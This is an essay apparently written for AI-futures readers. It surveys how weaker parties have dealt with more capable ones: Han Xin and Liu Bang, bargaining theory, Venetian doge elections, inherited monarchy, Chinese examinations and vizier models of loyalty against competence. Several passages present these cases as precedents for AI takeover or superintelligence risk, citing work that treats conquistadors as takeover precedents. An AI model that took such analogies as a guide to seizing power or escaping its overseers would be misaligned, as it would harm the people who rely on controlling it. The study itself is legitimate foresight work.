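# Historical precedents for relating to entities more capable than oneself

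## What a more capable party is, and the positions a weaker one can be in

People have often had to deal with others who were better than them at something important. Kings hired generals who could outfight them, towns relied on foreign merchants, child monarchs had regents who ruled for them, and small states bordered large ones. Horses, dogs and cattle live under humans, who plan better than they do. Historians, economists and political scientists have mostly studied these relationships separately. Recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have begun to consider them together, as precedents for a time when people may live alongside machines that do most things better than they do.

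In this report, "more capable" means better at a particular task, such as fighting, planning, trading or running an office, or better equipped for it, for instance with ships or guns. It doesn't imply greater worth. A capability gap is the difference between two parties at one such task, so each party can be more capable than the other at different tasks. For example, a general may be better at fighting than his king but worse at judging men.

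### Capability and power

The more capable party does not always get its way. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. He added that power might come from any personal quality or combination of circumstances. Skill is therefore one possible source of power, but so are numbers, official position and allies.

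The career of the Chinese general Han Xin illustrates the difference between the two ideas well. He fought for Liu Bang, king of Han, in the civil war that followed the fall of the Qin dynasty in the late third century BC. The historian Sima Qian wrote his biography about a century later, and the Chinese Text Project has it in Chinese and English. Han Xin conquered the state of Zhao with inexperienced troops, whom he positioned with their backs to a river so that they could not run. Later he dammed another river with about ten thousand sandbags, lured an enemy army into the shallows and released the water.

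Liu Bang was losing on his own front. He escaped from a besieged town with a single companion, crossed the Yellow River, and at dawn rode into Han Xin's camp claiming to be a royal envoy. While Han Xin was still in bed, Liu Bang took the seals of command from the bedchamber, called the officers together and gave them new posts. By the time Han Xin woke, he had lost command of his army. Weber had a narrower term for what Liu Bang relied on, translated as "imperative control", which is the probability that a given group will obey a given command. Liu Bang would probably have lost a battle against his general, but he did not have to fight one because the officers obeyed him.

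Years later, Liu Bang, by then emperor, arrested Han Xin on a charge of rebellion, then pardoned him and cut his rank. Afterwards the two men talked about how many soldiers various generals could handle. Han Xin said the emperor could handle at most 100,000, but that for himself, the more the better. The emperor laughed and asked why, in that case, Han Xin was his captive. Han Xin replied that the emperor could not lead soldiers but was good at leading generals, and also had Heaven's favour.

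Some of that is flattery, and Sima Qian may have polished the dialogue. But if Han Xin was right, Liu Bang was skilled at a different task, which control of the army happened to depend on.

### Delegation, exits and promises

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Agents have aims of their own and usually know more about the work than the principal does. Liu Bang, as principal, ordered Han Xin to attack the state of Qi, then sent an envoy who persuaded Qi to submit, but nobody told Han Xin to stop. An adviser named Kuai Tong pointed out that the envoy had won more than seventy cities by talking, while Han Xin had needed over a year to take fifty-odd by force. Han Xin attacked, and the king of Qi, who thought the envoy had tricked him, boiled the envoy alive. Liu Bang would have gained Qi without the attack, but it brought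 credit to Han Xin, who soon wrote to ask for the title of acting king there.

Liu Bang received the letter during another siege and began to curse. Two advisers trod on his foot and whispered that he was in no position to forbid it. He gave Han Xin the full title instead.

Liu Bang gave way because Han Xin might have gone elsewhere. A party's outside option is what it would get by leaving the relationship or refusing the deal. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses a house sale to show when such an option matters. Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. If both are equally patient, they will probably settle at £60,000. Now another buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer. If the offer is £59,000, the price stays at £60,000, because Mohan knows that she would not walk away to take less. If it is £63,000, Mohan has to match it.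 The price is therefore £60,000 or the outside offer, whichever is higher.

Economists had often calculated this differently, taking the outside offer as the seller's starting point and splitting the remaining gain. For the £59,000 offer, that method gives £64,500, halfway between the offer and Mohan's limit. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions against each other and found that the one based on real willingness to leave did well compared with the conventional one.

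After Han Xin became king of Qi, an envoy from the rival king, Xiang Yu, told him that whichever side he joined would win, and Kuai Tong urged him to stay neutral and split the country three ways. He turned both of them down, so it is doubtful that he would ever have left Liu Bang. But Liu Bang could not know that and had to reward him as though he might. The envoy also rightly warned Han Xin that he was safe only while Xiang Yu lived, since his outside option was about to disappear.

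Many weaker parties have no good way to leave. For them, the inside option matters more. This is Muthoo's term for what each side gets while a dispute continues. Muthoo argued that in a marriage where divorce would make both partners miserable, the one who suffers less from the fighting tends to get the better terms.

Han Xin stayed loyal partly out of gratitude, since Liu Bang had shared food and clothes with him, and partly because he reckoned that after his services the king would never take Qi away. He was relying on a promise nobody could enforce. A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later be able to profit by breaking it. Political scientists know the idea from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states fight when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both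 better off. He found essentially two answers: each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or the sides cannot trust each other to keep the bargain.

Both appear in Han Xin's case. Once Xiang Yu had lost, Liu Bang seized Han Xin's army by surprise a second time, moved him to a different kingdom, and then took that away too. In 196 BC the empress had Han Xin killed. After the victory, Liu Bang would have had the same reasons to break any oath he had sworn during the war. Han Xin, in turn, could not prove that he would never rebel. Kuai Tong had told him that his achievements alone would frighten any master he served. Sima Qian does report a plot at the end, but his account includes a private talk for which Han Xin had sent the attendants away, so it is hard to see who could have recorded it.

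A party can sometimes solve the problem by arranging in advance to be punished for a breach. Muthoo described governments that make public pledges before trade talks so that voters will punish them for backing down. If both governments do this, however, they may be unable to agree on anything.

### Four positions

How much a weaker party can do about a capability gap depends a good deal on where it stands.

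The weaker party may choose or employ the more capable one, as Liu Bang did. It then starts out in control, because it sets the task, pays the wages and can dismiss the other. That control is at risk if the servant gains resources of its own, as when Egypt's slave soldiers killed their sultan in 1250 and took over the state.

A weaker party can instead be ruled or looked after by a more capable one. A child king under a regent did not choose the regent, cannot leave, and may be unable to tell good care from bad. He has to depend on other protections, such as the law, a rival guardian or the regent's affection for him.

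Parties may also meet as outsiders, with no ruler or court above them both. A small state facing a large one can ally, trade, pay, hide or fight while keeping its own government. But no one is there to enforce their agreements, so commitment problems are worst here.

Finally, the weaker party may be in the position that animals are in with people. Animals cannot negotiate terms in words or hold anyone to a promise. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the commentator Noah Smith (2026) described being bitten by a pet rabbit and noted that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves, so that they can train them and, if necessary, restrain them. Smith worried that living with AI would be like living beside the tiger. He also observed that humans have been the most intelligent thing on the planet for all of recorded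 history. No historical record therefore describes people living beside a more intelligent species. The available evidence comes from how people have treated animals, and all of it was written by people, the more capable party.

Skilled minorities are a mixed case. Merchants, craftsmen or officials from a minority may be far better than their hosts at trade or administration, but the hosts have the soldiers and make the laws, so they can tax or expel people whose work they cannot replace.

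Parties can also move from one position to another. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that matches thirteen risks from superintelligent AI with historical cases, recounts how a general of China's Ming dynasty opened a pass in the Great Wall to Manchu forces in 1644 because he wanted help against rebels who had taken Beijing. The Manchus defeated the rebels, entered the capital and put their own emperor on the throne. The Ming side had first dealt with the Manchus as outsiders, then partly hired them as allies, and finally became their subjects.

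### How writers on AI came to collect cases

In an early collection of cases, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked how conquistadors had taken so much of the world so quickly. He warned that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail, and thought they might be suggestive but proved nothing about AI.

The interest broadened with a workshop on 14 July 2025 called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria. The workshop was about what a stable society might look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised it (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). Their notice, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed history among the fields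 they meant to build on, along with political theory, economics and others.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes two talks that show the use and limits of historical precedent. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition has sometimes pushed states into cutting protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell responded with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states compete. If Patell is right, the pattern MacInnes found depends on the number of rivals, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a world with two powers.

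Richard Ngo's talk was about weaker parties being looked after by stronger ones. Ngo expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and proposed "healthy asymmetric" relationships, such as those between parents and children, as a model for how they could relate to each other. The comparison is limited because children grow up and the difference in ability usually closes.

Duvenaud afterwards called historical parallels "a useful tool for foresight". In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* he made the more modest claim that they get people to think about the future in "near mode", concretely, as if it were close at hand. The modest claim is easier to accept, because Duvenaud offered no record of correct predictions based on such parallels. In the same summary, he wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive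 AGI.

Duvenaud's own examples are less dramatic than Kokotajlo's. Talking to Robert Wiblin, he pointed to English aristocrats, who had land and connections but mostly missed the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and to kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. A third workshop followed in Berkeley in May 2026. Its announcement, also titled *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included the question of which assumptions about civilization AGI will break. Any historical precedent that depends on one of those assumptions will be misleading.

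### Famous cases and fair comparisons

Before testing whether a historical case fits AI, it helps to know how the case was chosen. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* picks its examples because a similar pattern had already done serious harm. That is a reasonable way to show that something can happen, but it doesn't show how often. Most people's historical examples are slanted the same way, because chroniclers write about coups and conquests and say little about a general who served for thirty years and retired.

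The distortion can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 rulers each employed a general more capable than themselves, and ten of those generals seized the throne. If chroniclers recorded all ten seizures but only ten of the 190 uneventful cases, a reader would conclude that such generals seize the throne half the time, when the true rate is one in twenty.

A fair comparison would choose its cases before looking at how they ended. For example, it could include every regency in one kingdom over two centuries, instead of the regencies people remember. It would judge the capability gap from what contemporaries knew beforehand, because a man who has taken a throne looks very able in hindsight. It would include rulers with mediocre servants, since some of them lost their thrones too. And it would define failure as a loss to the dynasty or to its subjects, over a set number of years.

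In the same biography, when the empress wanted Han Xin dead, the chancellor, Xiao He, persuaded him to come to the palace, though he was ill, to offer congratulations on a victory that had not happened. Xiao He had also served Liu Bang with great ability, but he was still in office. Sima Qian blamed Han Xin's end on boasting and lack of humility. But Han Xin had also commanded armies and ruled a kingdom, while Xiao He ran the government at home. We can't tell from two careers which difference mattered.

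## Choosing a ruler or commander

Liu Bang was already king, so he could dismiss Han Xin. People who choose a king, or send a general off with an army, have less control afterwards, so a lot depends on how they choose. They want someone who is good at the job and won't turn on them, and they want the losing candidates to accept the result. Methods that help with one of these aims often do badly on another.

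### Lot and election in Athens

In the fourth century BC the citizens of Athens drew lots for most public offices. Aristotle, in *Athenian Constitution*, listed only three exceptions in the routine running of the city: the military treasurer, the commissioners of the fund that paid for festival seats, and the superintendent of springs. The Athenians elected these officials and, Aristotle wrote, every military officer, including the ten generals.

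Choosing officers by lot takes no account of ability, so it makes sense only where most candidates could do the job, or where a bad officer can't do much harm. Most Athenian offices were like that. They lasted a year, colleagues usually shared the work, and an audit followed. Unlike an election, the draw gave rich or famous men no advantage, and whoever won it owed nobody a favour.

The Athenians elected their generals. A general could lose the army in a single battle, and voters could judge him on his past campaigns. At first they elected one from each of the ten tribes. Later they chose all ten from the whole citizen body, which suggests that they had come to care more about skill than about giving each tribe its share. A man could hold most civilian offices only once, but he could be general as often as voters elected him. Plutarch says that Pericles held the post for fifteen years in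 a row. Re-election kept experienced men in command at the risk that one of them would become too powerful, and the Athenians had other ways to guard against that, such as ostracism.

Elections also tend to draw on a small group. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections*, a series on pre-modern armies, argued that voting in Greek cities and Rome mostly settled which members of a landed elite would hold office. Kings also had few candidates for command, since their great landowners would not have accepted commoners in the role. Devereaux added that rulers vetted generals for loyalty even more than for ability.

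Selection by lot could also be corrupted. The Athenians once divided some posts among the demes, the local districts of Attica, but Aristotle reported that the demes sold them. The city then drew lots for those posts by tribe instead, and the tribes were much larger.

### The doge of Venice

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the nobles of Venice combined the two methods in a ten-round procedure for choosing the doge, who was head of state for life. The first draw was from the Great Council, which had about 480 members in 1268. No two members of a family could sit in the same group of electors. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) sets out the rounds as follows.

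| Round | Method | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | – | 30 electors |
| 2 | Lot | – | 9 electors |
| 3 | Election | 7 of 9 | 40 electors |
| 4 | Lot | – | 12 electors |
| 5 | Election | 9 of 12 | 25 electors |
| 6 | Lot | – | 9 electors |
| 7 | Election | 7 of 9 | 45 electors |
| 8 | Lot | – | 11 electors |
| 9 | Election | 9 of 11 | 41 electors |
| 10 | Election | 25 of 41 | The doge |

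In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) worked out the odds under the Venetian procedure and found some sense in it, though it looks absurd and took a long time. They imagined a council split into two loyal factions. A faction with enough votes in one group fills the next group with its own members. If neither has enough, they share the seats in proportion.

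On these assumptions, a faction's chance of getting its doge depended heavily on how many of the nine men left after the second draw were its own. With seven it was certain to succeed, and with two or fewer it had no chance. Three gave it about a 20% chance, four 39%, five 61% and six 80%. By these figures, a faction with 30% of a large council would win a little under one election in five, whereas it would never win a simple majority vote.

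Minorities could benefit even when they lost. If neither faction had seven of the nine, they had to bargain over the next list, and either could hold up the election. Mowbray and Gollmann calculated that, with 480 voters, such a split was more likely than not once the smaller faction had 138 supporters, or about 29%. A majority leader therefore had a reason to treat the minority decently. His supporters also had a reason to recruit widely, because if a doge shared a fixed reward among his followers, each follower's expected reward was highest when the faction made up about three-quarters of the council.

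The effect on bribery was mixed. In a majority vote, a briber who buys just over half the voters is sure to win, and one who buys fewer gets nothing. Under the Venetian rules, by the same formula, a briber would need more than three-quarters of the voters for a nine-in-ten chance of winning, but less than a quarter for a one-in-ten chance. Making a near-certain win harder to buy is probably worth making an outside chance easier to buy if the main fear is that one family will take over for good.

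The calculation assumes that the briber pays before the draw. If he could reach the nine afterwards, he would need to bribe far fewer men, so the Venetians shut the electors away. The person drawing the lots was another weak point. At first a noble drew them. From 1328 a boy did, the first one a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. As Mowbray and Gollmann pointed out, a faction could have trained a boy and sent him out at the right moment.

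Voters could also hide whom they supported. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, went from 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. Critics said that his supporters had been voting for a man nobody wanted, so that others would move to Foscari as the lesser evil, and had then all switched to him at once. He was doge for 34 years, longer than anyone else.

After 1268 a doge followed a member of his own family only twice in 75 elections, compared with seven times among the 43 earlier doges. All seven cases date from before the Venetians stopped doges from naming a co-ruler in the eleventh century, so the new rules did not end family succession, though they may have kept it from coming back.

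None of this helped much in finding an able doge. The nobles preferred old men, who would not serve long, and the average doge after 1268 served less than seven years. They could tolerate a mediocre doge because they had limited his powers by law.

### What an able king was worth

A king with unconstrained power is a different case. Hereditary monarchy is useful for studying the effect of a ruler's ability because the throne went to the next in line, whatever he was like.

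In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. To measure the rulers' ability, they started with the work of Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer who graded royalty from biographies and reference books in the early twentieth century. Woods rated 123 of these rulers as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. He also graded how well each state did during each reign in areas such as finance, war, trade and public order.

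Woods knew how each reign had turned out, so he may have called kings clever because their countries prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore also measured changes in each state's territory and urban population, which did not depend on Woods's opinion. They also needed a cause of differences in ability that was unrelated to how the state was doing, and they used inbreeding.

The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain had a coefficient of 25.36%, even though his parents were uncle and niece rather than siblings, because the Habsburgs had married relatives for generations. He did not talk until he was four, and Woods described him as an imbecile. Carlos III, who inherited the same throne in 1759, had a coefficient of only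 3.9%, and Woods thought him enlightened and efficient.

Royal families did not know that inbreeding did this kind of damage, so they did not choose marriages to prevent it. Birth worked a little like a lottery that gave some states abler kings than others. The comparison isn't perfect, because a dynasty in trouble might have married its relatives more often and also left its heirs a weaker state. But the results held up when Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the inbreeding from grandparents and earlier generations.

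The effects were large. When a ruler's ability was one standard deviation higher, which is a bit less than one step on Woods's three-step scale, the state's territory grew by about 16% more over the reign and its urban population by 14% more. Abler kings fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. Territory is a questionable measure of success, since one king's gain is often another's loss. The harm came mainly from the most inbred 30% of rulers, so the study is better evidence for the harm done by a seriously unfit king than for the benefit of replacing a decent king with a brilliant one.

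A king's ability made no detectable difference to territory or urban population where a parliament or similar body had substantially limited the crown before his reign began. In England, the link between ability and performance disappears after 1600. The estimate for limited monarchs is less precise than the main result because there were fewer of them and inbreeding predicted their ability less well. Still, the result fits how the Venetians treated their doges. A parliament that can stop a foolish king can presumably also stop a clever one, so a country that limits its ruler gives up the gains from a good one to avoid the losses from a bad one.

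### Why people put up with inheritance

Leaving the choice of king to birth seems reckless if kings mattered so much. The usual defence is that inheritance prevents fights over the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this in *Delivering Stability* (2014) on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

One argument for primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, builds on the work of the economist Gordon Tullock. A ruler without an heir cannot promise his supporters that anyone will reward them after his death, so as he ages they start looking for a new patron. If he names an heir, the heir has a motive to get rid of him. Primogeniture eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next, and a son is usually young enough to wait. In some Slavic states, the king's brother inherited first. A brother of about the same age may not outlive the king, which gives him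 a stronger motive to depose or kill him.

Rivals at home overthrew or killed 16% of monarchs under primogeniture, 49% under election and 57% where brothers inherited. Average reigns were 21.6, 12.4 and 9.1 years, respectively. Kings may have introduced primogeniture only once they were already secure, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared states with themselves at different times. The risk of being overthrown was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This may overstate the benefit of primogeniture, because they counted a new succession law only if an heir had succeeded under it and survived his first year, which excluded attempts that collapsed at once.

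In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies removed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, and this disadvantage took 200 to 300 years to turn into an advantage. Kokkonen and Sundell suggested that the rule had put inexperienced and inept men on the throne, and it sometimes put children there. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a summary of their later book, says that election and inheritance by brothers produced adults who were readier for battle.

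The two studies measure different things, so their findings are compatible. Carlos II counts as a success for primogeniture because he died of natural causes after 35 years as king. But his reign was miserable for Spain and, because he had no children, ended in a war of succession, which primogeniture is meant to prevent.

### Examination in China

In China the throne was hereditary, but for most of the period from 605 to 1905 the emperors recruited officials by examination. Candidates wrote essays on the Confucian classics and took no military tests, but as officials they governed provinces and sometimes led armies.

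By the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), China's civil service examination had three stages. The first was held in the capital of each prefecture twice every three years. A man who passed joined the gentry, which freed him from taxes and corporal punishment. The second was a provincial examination every three years, and the last was a national one in Beijing, where the emperor supervised the final ranking. Clerks copied out every essay so that examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting.

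Almost any man could enter imperial China's civil service exams, as often as he liked. About two million men competed each time for some 30,000 places at the first stage. Preparation was expensive. By one estimate, a family needed about an acre and a half of land to support one candidate, and 30–40% of households had that much. Clans sometimes paid for clever boys from poorer homes. The government also gave each prefecture a fixed quota of passes, so that one region could not take all the places.

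In September 1905 the Qing court abolished the imperial examination system. Reformers had complained for years that the system rewarded obedience and memory instead of technical knowledge. Japan's victory over Russia, which they attributed to modern schools, strengthened their case. Six years later a revolution ended the dynasty.

In *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, Bai and Jia (2015) asked whether the abolition of China's civil service exam in 1905 was connected to the revolution of 1911. Exam quotas hardly changed while populations did, so men in some prefectures had much better chances of passing than men in others, and lost more when the exam was abolished. Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. After the abolition, a prefecture with a quota per head one standard deviation higher was 7.7 percentage points more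 likely to produce revolutionaries, an increase equal to about half the average rate. There was no such trend before the abolition. A prefecture with that higher quota was also about five points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911.

Quotas did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 broke out, which counts against the idea that high-quota prefectures were simply more rebellious. Bai and Jia concluded that the anger came mainly from commoners who had hoped to rise. The new route favoured families who could afford to send their sons abroad to study. In the version published in 2016, Bai and Jia also reported that men who had studied in Japan contributed to the revolution. Their evidence explains where revolutionaries came from better than it explains why the dynasty fell, since the Qing had many other troubles.

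If they are right, though, the examinations also built support for the government. Nearly everyone failed, but a man who might pass next time had a reason to be loyal. The reformers of 1905 focused on getting better officials and gave much less thought to the candidates who were still trying to pass.

### Sweden invites a marshal

Sometimes a country has no suitable candidate of its own. In 1809, Russia was conquering Finland, which had belonged to Sweden for centuries, and Swedish officers overthrew their king. Parliament passed a constitution limiting the crown's power and gave the throne to the king's uncle, Charles XIII, who was sixty and had no heir. It then chose a Danish prince to succeed him, but the prince died suddenly in May 1810.

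A young lieutenant, Carl Otto Mörner, went to Paris and, without authorization, offered the Swedish succession to Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, one of Napoleon's marshals. The Swedish government arrested Mörner when he came home, but the idea gained support, and in August parliament elected Bernadotte crown prince. Bernadotte was an experienced general and administrator, he had treated Swedish prisoners well in 1806, and he had an eleven-year-old son to succeed him. He also belonged to no Swedish faction. Genoa and other Italian cities had once hired magistrates from elsewhere for the same reason.

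The obvious drawback of choosing an outsider is that his aims may differ from those of his supporters. Many of Bernadotte's supporters expected him to win Finland back with Napoleon's help. He decided that Sweden could never hold it against Russia, so he allied with the tsar in 1812, fought Napoleon in 1813, and in 1814 forced Denmark to give up Norway, which entered a union with Sweden. He was king from 1818 to 1844, and his descendants still reign. His judgement was probably better than that of the men who elected him, but they could not have made him do what they wanted.

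People remember Sweden's choice of Bernadotte because it worked. In 1573 the Polish nobles elected Henry of Valois, brother of the king of France. When his brother died the next year, Henry slipped out of Kraków at night to claim the French throne. An able outsider often has good prospects elsewhere, and even Bernadotte seems to have hoped for the French crown when Napoleon fell in 1814.

### Signs that a method is failing

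One bad ruler is weak evidence against a method of selection, because every method produces some bad rulers. It is more worrying when people start to bypass the method, as they did in Athens when posts could be bought. In China, the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province in 1781 for selling degrees, and in the Qing dynasty's last decades the government itself sold the lower degrees to raise money.

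Taking the throne by force is a clearer sign. In one of their main comparisons, Kokkonen and Sundell found that a monarch's risk of losing the throne was about 80% higher if domestic rivals had overthrown the previous monarch. Some of that increase must come from civil wars already under way. But once a few men have taken a throne by force, others have less reason to wait for a legal succession.

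Unfairness can be harder to see, especially if the rules are complicated. In 1528 the Genoese rewrote their constitution to end a feud within the ruling class. They sorted the nobles into 28 groups and gave each equal representation, using an elaborate mixture of lots and votes similar to Venice's. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated the rounds using the groups' actual membership and found the outcome so heavily biased that the reform could not have brought peace. Anyone copying Venice would have to check who wins under the rules, and how often.

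The slowest way for a selection system to fail is for its candidates to become less suited to the job while everyone still follows the rules. The Habsburgs followed their succession rules while each generation of heirs became more inbred, and nobody at court understood what was happening. In China, the civil service examinations stayed fair and popular long after the government began to need men who knew some engineering. ACOUP notes that a ruling class usually doubts its own training only after a humiliating defeat, and even that may not be enough. The Qing lost four wars to foreign powers between 1839 and 1895 but did not relax the rules for the examination essay until 1901.

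## Appointing ministers abler than their master

A ruler needs ministers, and some of them will be better than he is at finance, war or diplomacy. Talleyrand, Napoleon's foreign minister until 1807, was one of the best diplomats in Europe. In 1808, Napoleon took him to Erfurt to help win over Tsar Alexander I, but Talleyrand privately urged the tsar to stand up to Napoleon. Talleyrand had decided that the emperor was overreaching and would eventually fall. When Napoleon fell in 1814, Talleyrand led the provisional government and then became foreign minister to the restored king.

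Talleyrand was worth consulting for his judgement, which also helped him decide when to change sides. The skill that makes a servant useful can also make betrayal more attractive, a problem political scientists call the loyalty–competence trade-off.

### What the vizier knows

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled the trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Their model has a ruler, an enemy who wants to replace him, and a vizier, or chief minister. The ruler can't tell whether the enemy is strong enough to win, so he employs a vizier who can at least make a better guess. The enemy offers the vizier a reward for treason.

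A better-informed vizier can be bribed for less, even if he is no greedier. Suppose, as an invented example, that loyal service is worth 10 to the vizier. The enemy pays a bribe only if the plot succeeds, and the plot succeeds only if the enemy is strong, which is the case half the time. A vizier who can't tell whether the enemy is strong has an even chance of collecting, so he needs a bribe of 20 before treason is worth as much as service. A vizier who knows that the enemy is strong is sure to collect, so he needs only 10.

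The equations in a newer version of the model, by Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, give the same answer. Competence there is θ, the probability that the vizier reads the ruler's situation correctly, which runs from ½ (guesswork) to 1 (certainty). If the ruler is vulnerable with probability q, a vizier who sees signs of danger should believe that the danger is real with probability

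p = qθ / [qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)].

A loyal vizier warns the ruler of danger, and the ruler takes precautions, survives and pays him a wage, w. A disloyal vizier tells the ruler that all is well, and profits only if the danger is real. If the probability of that is p, the smallest reward that tempts him is w/p. With a wage of 10, that is 10/p.

| Chance that the vizier reads the situation correctly | Smallest tempting bribe, ruler vulnerable 50% of the time | Smallest tempting bribe, ruler vulnerable 60% of the time |
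|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 75% | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Now suppose that the enemy can pay at most 15. A ruler who is vulnerable half the time can safely employ a vizier who is right up to two-thirds of the time. If the ruler is vulnerable 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 57%, which is little better than a coin toss. Weaker rulers therefore have to employ less competent viziers, even though they need good advice more.

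Harsher punishment deters only a vizier who thinks his betrayal might fail. If a failed traitor also loses something worth 10, such as his estate, the ignorant vizier's price rises from 20 to 30. The price of the vizier who knows that the enemy is strong stays at 10, because he doesn't expect to fail. The ruler could pay him more, but then the vizier has to believe that the ruler will keep paying once the danger has passed, as Han Xin wrongly believed of Liu Bang.

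Sonin later called the work a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. The historical evidence is also rough. Egorov and Sonin pointed to the schooling of Stalin's secret-police officers. In the mid-1930s few of the men who ran the force, then called the NKVD, had been to university, and many had only a primary education. But most Soviet adults of that generation had little schooling, and the party favoured recruits from workers' families. Years at school are also a poor measure of skill at running informers. *Social and demographic portrait of NKVD workers at the regional level*, which draws on personnel files from the Orenburg region, reports serious changes in the qualifications required between 1937 and 1939, so the evidence depends on the year chosen. Nationally,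 the share of senior officers with higher education rose after the purges of those years, although Stalin had not become noticeably more trusting.

Egorov and Sonin (2026) tried to explain why some dictators get worse advice over time. They argued that a ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but a successor is more likely to kill him if he falls. He therefore cares more about loyalty and picks advisers who know less, so he makes worse decisions. They noted that Vladimir Putin had given high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and that he ignored experts who didn't support the war before invading Ukraine in 2022. Most of their examples are famous disasters, which can't show how often repression leads to one. They mentioned one exception, Francisco Franco, who brought capable economic reformers into the Spanish government in the late 1950s, about two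 decades into his rule. By their account, he had sharply reduced repression first.

*The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) covers a wider set of cases, cabinet ministers in sub-Saharan Africa after independence. A minister's risk of dismissal rose at first, then dropped once he was entrenched. The paper argues that leaders' fear for their own survival explains much of why many of these governments were short of competent people. The dismissal pattern fits that account, but leaders might also have needed a few years to find out which ministers were incompetent.

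### When a ruler needs talent anyway

*Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Shih, Zhang and Liu, challenges the view that a threatened ruler should prefer mediocrity. It models a ruler whose regime will collapse unless someone handles a crisis beyond the ruler's own skills. In the model, the ruler always prefers a competent lieutenant if such threats are serious enough and he can purge people afterwards. Saddam Hussein put incompetent loyalists in crucial posts, and in 2003 his government and army collapsed within three weeks of the American-led invasion.

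In their model, each crisis that the lieutenant solves brings him followers, knowledge and prestige, until he may be able to overthrow the ruler. The ruler must then choose between purging him, which leaves nobody to handle the next crisis, and risking a coup. The two can still coexist for a long time if each needs a skill that only the other has. This describes Liu Bang's dealings with Han Xin fairly well, both before and after the defeat of Xiang Yu.

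The disagreement with Egorov and Sonin is partly about which enemy the ruler fears. A ruler who mainly fears conspirators at court has reason to avoid clever ministers, while one who faces an invasion may have to use them, and many rulers have faced both threats at once.

A minister may also be disloyal because he expects to find work after his master falls. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models ministers who can get jobs under the next ruler, and finds that competent ones are less loyal. Talleyrand could expect any French government to want him, so he had less reason to keep Napoleon in power than a minister whom only Napoleon would employ. In the model, rulers who care about economic results hire abler ministers and lose power sooner. A long reign is therefore not evidence of a well-run economy, since the ruler may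 have lasted by hiring ministers whom no one else would employ.

Talleyrand never tried to make himself emperor, but some ministers want the throne. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) points out that economists usually take for granted who is the principal and who is the agent. In a dictatorship no court protects the ruler's position, so the agent, here the minister, can try to take it. He may also be unable to resign safely, because the dictator could treat that as a betrayal and imprison or kill him. A coup can then be his only real alternative to continuing to serve.

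Their model also covers what happens after a coup. A competent agent makes more money for the ruler but is more likely to win a fight for power, and he has more to gain from winning because he would be better at stopping the next coup. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Models of Autocracy* (2026), rulers who do employ an agent choose one who is neither too competent nor too incompetent, and abler rulers are willing to employ abler agents.

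Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* names the possible outcomes after real rulers and ministers. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable but no match for Trotsky. Kemal Atatürk, a very able ruler, worked for most of his fifteen years in power with İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat. Gehlbach thought such pairs were rare and partly a matter of luck. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because it is easy to find a dictator who fits each type. But the link between the ruler's ability and the agent's matches Han Xin's remark that Liu Bang was good at leading generals.

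### Court eunuchs

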